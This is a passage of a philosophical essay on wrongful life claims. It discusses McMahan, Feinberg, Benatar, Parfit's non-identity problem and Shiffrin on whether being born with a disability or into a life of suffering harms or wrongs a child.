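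A lawyer may object that this kind of harm is useless in court, because damages depend on a comparison. McMahan himself saw serious obstacles here. He wrote that in many cases no amount of money could make the child's life worth living, and he thought an award would then be of no benefit to the child. That conclusion seems too pessimistic. If nursing and pain relief reduced Ruth's evils from 80 to 50, her balance would rise from −60 to −30, so her life would still be bad, but half as bad. In 2009 McMahan wrote that raising the well-being of someone below zero counts as reducing a harm, and such an award seems to do exactly that.

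### Wronged by being born

Ruth could also complain that she was wronged. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg wrote that a "right not to be born" is shorthand for the moral requirement that nobody bring a child into the world without assuring certain minimal conditions of well-being. Some interests are so basic that a person cannot pursue any others unless the basic ones are met. Feinberg called the child's claims to those minimal conditions birthrights. If these claims are certain to go unmet, whoever brings the child into the world wrongs the child. By 1986, Feinberg had repudiated part of the book's position and held that a child whose life is this bad is harmed as well as wronged.

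The right comes into being with the child, when it is already certain that nobody can satisfy it. This answers the usual objection that a right needs somebody to hold it and that nobody exists to do so before the child does. Abortion raises a harder problem. Feinberg accepted that if abortion were the only way to prevent such a life, and if the mother could know this in advance, she would seem to have a moral duty to end the pregnancy. He stressed how uncertain the second condition was, but anyone who shares Lord Justice Stephenson's worries in *McKay* will still find this hard to accept.

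Steinbock and McClamrock think Feinberg sets the minimum much too low. They propose a principle of parental responsibility, under which people should try not to have children unless they can give them a decent chance of a good life. Creating a child without that chance, they argue, is unfair to the child, who starts out with "the deck stacked against them". They do not think a loving parent could defend the decision by saying that the child's life will be miserable but not so awful that the child longs for death.

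They considered more than the diagnosis when drawing the line. The singer Arlo Guthrie had a 50 percent risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal condition that usually appears between ages 35 and 50, and chose to have children. They allowed that he might reasonably have expected to give his children a life as good as his own. They were stricter about women with HIV. At the time, 20 to 30 percent of these women's babies caught the virus, and more than half of the infected children died before age seven. They judged it wrong to conceive knowingly in those conditions, although they admitted that most of the babies would escape infection.

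Their account applies beyond lives like Ruth's, to children who are glad to be alive. They argue that someone can be glad of an outcome and still have a complaint about how it came about. Suppose a district attorney frames an innocent man to advance a career, and the man wins his appeal, writes a book about it and becomes rich. He may be glad that it all happened, but the attorney still treated him unfairly. The example is of limited help because the man already existed and the attorney could have treated him better by leaving him alone, whereas nobody could have treated the child better by not creating the child. This difficulty matters less in Ruth's case, because she has no good life to set against her complaint.

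The principle is also a poor fit for most wrongful life lawsuits. It requires parents to consider the life their child will have, and the Curlenders did so when they took the blood test. It was the laboratory that failed the child, and the principle is about the duties of parents. Feinberg's birthrights apply more easily to that kind of defendant, because they bind anyone whose carelessness brings the child into the world.

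### Why is there no reason to create Clara?

If creating Ruth is bad for Ruth, then creating Clara seems to be good for Clara. There is a strong reason not to create Ruth, so there ought to be a reason to create Clara. Yet few people believe that the happiness a child would have gives a couple a reason to have the child. The belief that there is a reason not to create Ruth, combined with the belief that there is no such reason to create Clara, is called the procreation asymmetry. McMahan named it in 1981 and found it just as hard to justify in 2009.

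One option is to deny that creating Clara benefits her. Steinbock and McClamrock point out that when a couple decide not to have a child, there is nobody waiting "in the wings" who loses the gift of life. But if a couple decide not to create Ruth, there is nobody to feel relieved either. Anyone who denies Clara's benefit because never existing would not have been worse for her must therefore deny Ruth's harm as well. The effects on other people would then be the only reason to avoid creating a life of pure suffering. Some philosophers accepted this and added that others would have to end such a life as soon as it began. McMahan replies that this is not always possible before the child has suffered a great deal.

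Steinbock and McClamrock also quote a better version of the idea, from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren. Having a miserable child frustrates the interests of someone who will actually exist, while failing to have a happy child frustrates nobody's. Ruth will have a complaint if her parents create her, but nobody will have one if Clara's parents do not create her. Warren's version explains a good deal, but it still has to explain why Clara has no complaint about her evils of 20. The natural answer is that her goods make up for them, which means that her goods count for something.

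Another option is to accept that existing is good for Clara but deny that this gives anyone a reason to create her. McMahan distinguishes two ways goods can count, by cancelling evils and by giving a reason to act. The common view seems to be that in decisions about having children, goods only cancel evils. On this view, Clara's first 20 units of good cancel her evils, which makes it permissible to create her, and the other 60 have no effect on the decision. McMahan calls this "strikingly ad hoc", since goods count in both ways everywhere else.

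In his later paper, McMahan tests the view that the goods in a life can only cancel its evils. Suppose a couple will have either a child who lives for 80 good years or a different child who lives for 60. Nearly everyone sees a reason to prefer the longer life. But if goods could only cancel evils, the extra 20 years would make no difference, because the goods in each life have already cancelled its evils. One possible reply is that goods give reasons only once it is settled that someone will exist. The philosopher Jonathan Glover observed that a policy of picking the best apples does not commit anyone to picking as many as possible. McMahan answers that a person with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick better ones.

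McMahan also argues from consistency. Suppose that creating the 80-year life is better than creating the 60-year life, but no better than creating nobody. Then creating nobody is at least as good as creating the 80-year life, and so better than creating the 60-year life. That is absurd, because 60 good years are not a misfortune. He concedes that the argument may fail if these comparisons are too rough to combine this way.

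The remaining option is to accept that there is a reason to create Clara, but a weaker one than the reason not to create Ruth. This difference is not ad hoc, since most people already think it worse to harm someone than to fail to give an equal benefit. McMahan supports this view by appealing to human extinction, which most people think would be terrible partly because so many good lives would never be lived. But even a weak reason can outweigh a stronger one if enough is at stake. Creating a person who will live happily for 80 years might then matter more than saving someone who has two years left. Some number of new happy people would outweigh the life of one existing person, and there would be a moral presumption against abortion. In 2009 McMahan found such results "very difficult to believe". By 2012 he was arguing that there is a reason to create happy people, though he admitted that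 he had not solved the problems this raises.

Accepting a weak reason seems the least bad of these options, because the others require us either to give up the claim that Ruth's life is bad for her or to treat goods in a way that nobody has explained. The choice between the last two options matters less for wrongful life than it may appear, because that dispute is about what people owe to possible happy children, and Ruth's life still counts as −60 under both.

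### Benatar: is every life a harm?

Goods might also cancel evils at less than their full value. If they counted for half, a child with goods of 60 and evils of 40 would have a life worth living, but it would still be wrong to create that child, since 30 is less than 40. It would not be wrong to create Clara, whose goods would count for 40 against evils of 20. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the goods of a life cancel none of its evils when we decide whether to create someone.

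Benatar argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that their absences differ. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, if Clara never exists, the absence of the bad things in her life is good and the absence of the good things is not bad. Not creating her has an advantage and no drawback, even if the only bad thing in her life would have been a single headache. He claims that this difference also explains the procreation asymmetry.

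McMahan disputes this difference. Benatar says that nobody feels regret for the sake of a happy person who never existed, but nobody can feel relief for the sake of a miserable one either. If the absence of Ruth's pain is good although it is good for no one, it must be good impersonally, and it is then unclear why the absence of Clara's happiness is not impersonally bad. Benatar told McMahan that he does not rest his view on impersonal value, but without it the argument seems to treat two similar absences differently for no reason.

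McMahan then tests the view with a choice. Two couples will each have a child unless they get birth control, and there is enough for only one couple. The first couple's child would live for about two years in unremitting pain, with almost no good experiences. The second couple's child would very probably have a long and unusually happy life, but over more than 80 years would suffer slightly more in total than the first child. If the good in a life cannot offset its suffering, only the total suffering matters, and the birth control should go to the second couple. The child in unremitting pain would then be born instead of the one who would have flourished. McMahan doubts that even Benatar could accept this.

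A defender of Benatar could say that his argument compares existing with never existing, and that a different principle should decide between two possible children. But any sensible principle for that choice would let the good things in the happy child's life make up for its suffering. Benatar then needs to explain why they can make up for it when the alternative is a child in agony but not when the alternative is no child at all.

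## Is a child wronged by being created with a disability if the life is worth living?

Many people who bring wrongful life claims have lives nothing like Ruth's. Joy Turpin was deaf, and Evie Toombes is a successful show jumper. If a life is good for the person living it, nobody can object to its creation on the ground that it is bad for her. But a doctor whose carelessness led to her disability still seems to have done something wrong, and not only to her parents. McMahan devotes most of *Wrongful Life* (1998) to explaining what that wrong could be.

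### Two careless doctors

McMahan starts with two imaginary cases. In the Preconception Case, a couple ask a doctor to check whether either of them carries a gene for a moderately severe cognitive disability. The man does, but the doctor carelessly tells them there is no risk, and they conceive a child with the disability. After a proper test, a specialist would have taken a single sperm from the man, corrected the gene and fertilized an egg in the laboratory. The sperm would almost certainly have been a different one, and McMahan stipulates that the egg would have been different too, so the couple would have had a different child.

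In the Prenatal Case, a doctor carelessly prescribes a powerful drug to a woman who is eight months pregnant. The drug damages the fetus's brain, and the child is born with a similar disability. If the woman had not taken the drug, the same child would have been born without the disability. A lawyer would call this an ordinary prenatal injury.

Suppose that both children have lives worth living. The doctor in the Prenatal Case left the child worse off. In the Preconception Case, if the doctor had been careful, this child would never have existed, and a life worth living cannot be worse for someone than never existing. The carelessness was therefore not worse for the child. It was also not bad for the child in the noncomparative sense, because this child's life, like Clara's, contains more good than evil.

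This is the non-identity problem. It is hard to say what the doctor did wrong if the only apparent victim owes a worthwhile life to the doctor's conduct. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the problem and gave it its best-known treatment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* extends it beyond medicine to a "disturbingly large segment" of all choices about the future, since many policies affect when people conceive, and so who is born.

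One possible answer is that the doctor wronged only the parents. McMahan tests this with a couple, both genetic engineers, who want a child who will never wish to live independently. They alter a sperm so that their child will have a cognitive disability. They get what they wanted, and the child has a life worth living, but most people would still object. Even the parents in the Preconception Case may come to love their child so much that they cannot sincerely wish they had had a different one, which makes it less obvious that the doctor's mistake was worse for them.

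The line between injuring a child and causing a different child to exist is not always clear. McMahan thinks that each of us began to exist only when our fetal brain became capable of consciousness, between about 20 and 28 weeks. If so, a drug that profoundly alters the brain early in pregnancy may cause a different person to exist instead of injuring the one who would have existed without it. He admits it would be strange if the same damage had such different results just before and just after that point, and he suggests that near the boundary there may be no fact about who would have existed. Most people would say that the drug injured the same child, but if McMahan is right, some claims that courts treat as prenatal injury are really wrongful life claims.

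### Parfit's medical programmes

Parfit asks us to imagine two rare conditions in women that cause the same disability in their children. Doctors can treat one during pregnancy, while the other is untreatable but always disappears within two months. A health service has planned a testing programme for each but can afford only one.

| | Pregnancy testing | Preconception testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | Those already pregnant | Those planning to conceive |
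| If the test is positive | Doctors treat the condition | Doctors advise waiting at least two months |
| Result each year | 1,000 children are born without a disability they would otherwise have had | 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it |
| If the service cancels it | Worse for 1,000 children | Worse for none of the children born |

Parfit believes the two programmes are equally worthwhile, and that it makes no moral difference which one the service cancels. He calls this the No-Difference View. He would keep preconception testing if it would detect more cases.

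Many people will agree with Parfit about the programmes, as McMahan does in this paper. But Parfit also concludes that when an effect is bad, its being worse for someone is never part of the basic explanation of why it is bad. He reasons that the objection to cancelling preconception testing cannot be that it is worse for the children. Since he thinks the objection to cancelling either programme is the same, he infers that being worse for the children is not the real objection in either case, and he then generalizes from this to all bad effects.

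McMahan resists this step, partly because of its implications for the ethics of abortion. Many people think it is less objectionable to end an early pregnancy than to injure the fetus slightly and let it be born with a minor disability. He explains this by saying that the injury is worse for the person who is later born, while an abortion the parents want is worse for nobody. Parfit's general claim would rule out this explanation.

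### Did the doctor harm the child?

Some philosophers answer that the child is a victim. Suppose a doctor gives a woman a poorly tested fertility drug that enables her to conceive but also causes her child to develop a dreadful disease later in life. It seems natural to say that the doctor harmed the child, even though the child would not have existed without the drug. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser asks whether the same reasoning applies to parents who conceive a disabled child when they could easily have conceived a different child instead.

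The extension is not straightforward, because the disease strikes someone who was healthy before, whereas the child in the Preconception Case has had the disability from the start. Defenders can borrow Feinberg's idea of a "harmed condition", one that results from an act of harming and sets back a person's interests as a whole. They can then say that the careless doctor caused the child to exist in such a condition.

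McMahan replies that plain looks and ordinary low intelligence also set back people's interests, and few people would say that parents harm a child by passing them on. The harm-based answer therefore has to count only sufficiently serious setbacks as harms. But suppose the doctor misses a gene that lowers IQ by about 60 points, and the couple have a child with an IQ of 90 instead of a different child with an IQ of 150. An IQ of 90 is within the ordinary range, so this child is not in a harmed condition. The doctor's carelessness still seems wrong, for much the same reason as before. So the harm-based answer is incomplete, though it may still be true, and McMahan allows that even a partial solution would be progress.

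His more damaging objection is that the goods of the child's life compensate for the disability. A surgeon may disfigure an unconscious patient to save the patient's life, and we do not complain of the harm because the patient gains more than he loses. The child in the Preconception Case also gains more than it loses. If the goods of a life could not make up for a harmed condition, there would always be an objection to having a child, since every conception carries some risk of serious disability. Parents could overcome it only by appealing to their own or other people's interests.

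McMahan argues that if the doctor is responsible for the disability because his mistake led to a child with that nature, he is equally responsible for the good parts of the same nature. This answers a defender who might say that the doctor caused the disability but not the good things in the child's life.

### Shiffrin: rescue and windfall

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the American legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives defenders of the harm-based answer a better reply. She denies that harms and benefits are simply amounts to add and subtract. A surgeon may harm a patient without consent to prevent a greater harm, death. It is much harder to justify harming someone without consent to give them a "pure benefit", a good whose absence would not have been a harm.

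Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighboring island. They are already comfortably off, and he cannot visit or communicate with them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He takes care to avoid hitting anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The man admits he is better off overall, but doubts he would have agreed to the risk. Shiffrin thinks the injured man has a legitimate complaint and that the donor owes him compensation for the arm.

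A child who is never created suffers nothing, so nobody can defend creating a child as a rescue. On Shiffrin's view, the goods of the child's life are a pure benefit, like the gold, and they come with burdens the child did not consent to. This undermines McMahan's comparison with surgery. It also means that the child can be glad to be alive and still have a claim.

The main objection to Shiffrin's argument is that it applies to everyone. All children will suffer illness and grief and will eventually die, and none of them agreed to it. Shiffrin accepts that having children is more morally hazardous than people usually suppose, but does not conclude that it is always wrong. McMahan finds it hard to believe that ordinary parents need an excuse of this kind. The gold example also differs from procreation, because the donor acted without asking an islander who already existed and was entitled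 to a say in what happened to his arm. Before conception, there is nobody whose refusal the parents could be ignoring.

Shiffrin also relies on a noncomparative account of harm, on which a harm is a condition that puts a person's will in serious conflict with their experience or circumstances. Gardner, in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, offers counterexamples to accounts of this type. A surgeon who gives a blind patient dim vision leaves the patient in a bad condition but does not harm them. A stroke that reduces a brilliant physicist to average intelligence harms him, although average intelligence is not a bad condition. Gardner still thinks that creating someone can be a harm, but she defends the claim without appealing to noncomparative badness. Her examples are strong against the idea that all harm is noncomparative, but weaker against McMahan, who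 also accepts comparative harm.

### Did the doctor violate the child's rights?

Another reply to the point about compensating goods appeals to rights, which can protect people even from acts that benefit them overall. Perhaps some disabilities are so serious that causing a child to exist with one violates the child's rights, even if the life is worth living.

McMahan asks us to imagine a fetus late in pregnancy with a fatal disease. The only treatment would save its life but cause a disability of this kind. Almost everyone would let doctors give the treatment. But it seems to violate the right because it causes the disability, and by hypothesis the benefit to the child does not excuse the violation.

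A defender can reply that the fetus also has a right to be saved, and that this right is more important. McMahan points out that theorists of rights usually consider a right against interference stronger than a right to help, which weakens the reply. He then moves the example to early pregnancy. On his view, nobody yet exists who could have a right to be saved, but a person with the disability will exist later. The rights-based answer would then allow doctors to treat the older fetus but forbid them to treat the younger one.

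This is a serious problem only for those who share his view of when we begin to exist. Someone who thinks a person exists from conception can say that both fetuses have a right to be saved, though that position has large consequences for abortion.

A simpler example is a problem for both the harm-based and the rights-based answers. In it, a couple can have only children with the disability in question. If the child's life would be worth living, most people think the couple may have the child. Yet this child has the same condition as the child in the Preconception Case. If the condition is what makes the doctor's act wrong, the couple act wrongly too. The doctor's case differs from theirs because a child without the disability could have been born instead.

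McMahan also considers whether a child could be a victim because their life seems worth living to them but is not. He thinks this was true of Hitler's life, but he can hardly think of a disability, predictable before birth, that would make it true of a child's. He also calls it the "height of presumption" to dispute someone's judgment that their own life is worth living, except in very rare cases.

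### A better-off child could have existed

Feinberg accepted that the doctor in such a case need not have harmed or wronged anyone, but he blamed the doctor for "wantonly introducing a certain evil into the world." The British philosopher John Harris similarly wrote of avoidable suffering. The suffering was avoidable only because a different child could have had at least as much good with less of it. This child could not have had the goods of his or her life without it.

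Parfit's more exact version of this idea is that if the same number of people will live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This principle explains what was wrong with the doctor's carelessness. It doesn't apply to the couple who can have only a disabled child, because their choice between one child and none affects how many people will live.

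It might also seem to explain why the doctor should pay. Suppose morality required him to spend up to $100,000 to ensure that the couple had the better-off child. If he failed to do so, he should surely spend at least that much to repair the result, most obviously by improving the disabled child's life.

McMahan shows why this does not follow. The doctor's offence was to make the world worse than it could have been, so he owes an improvement in the world, and this child has no special claim to it. If the same $100,000 would do more for another child who is equally badly off, he should give it to that child. The principle would also make compensation depend on luck. Of two children with the same disability, only the one whose parents could have had a better-off child instead could claim it.

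If Parfit is right that all reasons to promote well-being are impersonal, the child in the Prenatal Case has no special claim either, because the objection to what the doctor did is the same in both cases. That is very hard to accept, since the drug injured a child who would otherwise have had no disability.

The impersonal answer also conflicts with the procreation asymmetry. If having a happier child is better because it adds more good to the world, having a happy child seems better than having none. An analogy from Parfit might help. Someone who could save both of a stranger's arms only at great personal sacrifice may refuse to help. But if she makes the sacrifice, it would be wrong to save only one arm when the same sacrifice could save both. Similarly, perhaps a couple is permitted to have no child, but must have the happier child if they have one.

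McMahan answers that she may refuse because of the sacrifice involved. If she could save both arms without any sacrifice, she would have to do it. The analogy therefore supports the conclusion it was meant to avoid, that there is a reason to have the happy child but the burdens on the parents outweigh it. An impersonal view also strengthens the earlier worry about creating people rather than saving them, because starting a life and extending one both add good years to the world.

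### McMahan's Encompassing Account

He concludes that both kinds of reason count and that neither reduces to the other, a view he calls the Encompassing Account. When an effect is worse for someone, that is the whole reason to prevent it, and the fact that the world is also worse adds no further reason. When the world could have been better but the effect is worse for nobody, the reason to prevent it is impersonal.

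The objection to the doctor in the Prenatal Case is therefore that he made things worse for the child, while the objection in the Preconception Case is that a better-off child could have existed. McMahan holds that the Prenatal objection is at least as strong as the other. The two may be equally strong, which would explain why Parfit's programmes seem equally valuable. They might differ slightly, because the child in the Prenatal Case could reasonably think, "It could have been better for me," whereas the child in the Preconception Case could think only that someone better off might have existed instead, which is true of nearly everyone.

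Even if the two doctors behaved equally badly, the doctor in the Prenatal Case owes the child compensation, while the doctor in the Preconception Case may owe none, because that child was not his victim. McMahan suggests that this child may still have a claim to public support, like anyone else who is badly off through no fault of their own. Gosseries reached much the same position on French law.

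The Encompassing Account fits common judgments well, but it does not yet explain them. Failing to save a child who would have lived another seventy years seems far worse than failing to create a child who would have lived for seventy years. But when the effect is a disability, it seems to matter little or not at all whether it is worse for someone. McMahan admits that he cannot say why the difference is large in one comparison and small in the other, or how to combine the two kinds of reason in a single theory.

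### Does Evie Toombes have a claim after all?

The English case of Evie Toombes has the form of the Preconception Case, because with proper advice her mother would have conceived a different child later. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, an unfinished draft written after the trial, McMahan reconsidered whether a doctor could owe such a child anything.

Fairness seems to favor compensating Evie. If a doctor fails to recommend folic acid to a woman who is already pregnant, and the supplement would have prevented her child's spina bifida, the child might receive millions of pounds. It seems arbitrary that Evie should receive nothing because her mother's doctor made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, before conception. Perhaps she could claim enough compensation to make her as well off as the child her mother would otherwise have had.

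But McMahan now thinks that the No-Difference View is false as a general claim. Killing a 60-year-old who would have lived happily to 80 prevents twenty good years. Deliberately creating someone who will live to 60 instead of a different person who would have lived to 80 does too, but the killing is surely worse. He also imagines a woman who, on a whim, picks the least attractive of several willing men to father her child. The child is unattractive too, but it is implausible that she owes him damages. If she had chosen a handsome father and then disfigured the child, the child's claim would be much stronger. Such examples suggest that a child like Evie has a weaker claim, if any, than a child whom a doctor has made worse off.

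McMahan then adapts a case of Feinberg's that seems to help Evie. A careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport, breaking his passenger's arm. She misses her flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The driver saved her life by accident, but he still seems to owe her damages for the arm. Similarly, Evie's doctor may be answerable for her spina bifida and deserve no credit for her existence, which he neither intended nor foresaw.

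This is close to the reply that McMahan rejected in 1998, that the doctor is responsible for the disability but not for the good things in the child's life. It is more plausible as a claim about fault than as one about causes, because proper advice about folic acid is meant to prevent spina bifida. The analogy is still imperfect. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that to be harmed is to be worse off than one was before, rather than worse off than one would have been. On that view, the driver clearly harmed his passenger, whose arm was sound when she got into the taxi, but Evie had no earlier condition for the doctor to worsen. McMahan recognizes the difficulty and again suggests using the other child's expected well-being as the measure.

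He ends by tentatively distinguishing suffering from the loss of benefits. Many people think the reason not to create someone who will suffer is as strong as the reason not to inflict the same suffering on an existing person, but few think the same about benefits. If a disability causes repeated suffering, the child's claim may therefore be as strong as it would be in the Prenatal Case. If it only limits the good things in the child's life, the claim is weaker. He gives the example of Evie's feeding tube, which seems to deny her the pleasure of eating.

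This is a change from 1998, when McMahan thought the doctor might owe the child nothing. But many disabilities both cause suffering and limit benefits, and a court would have to separate the two. McMahan also needs to explain why suffering should give the child a full claim when the goods in the child's life outweigh it, since he argued in 1998 that those goods compensate for the harm.
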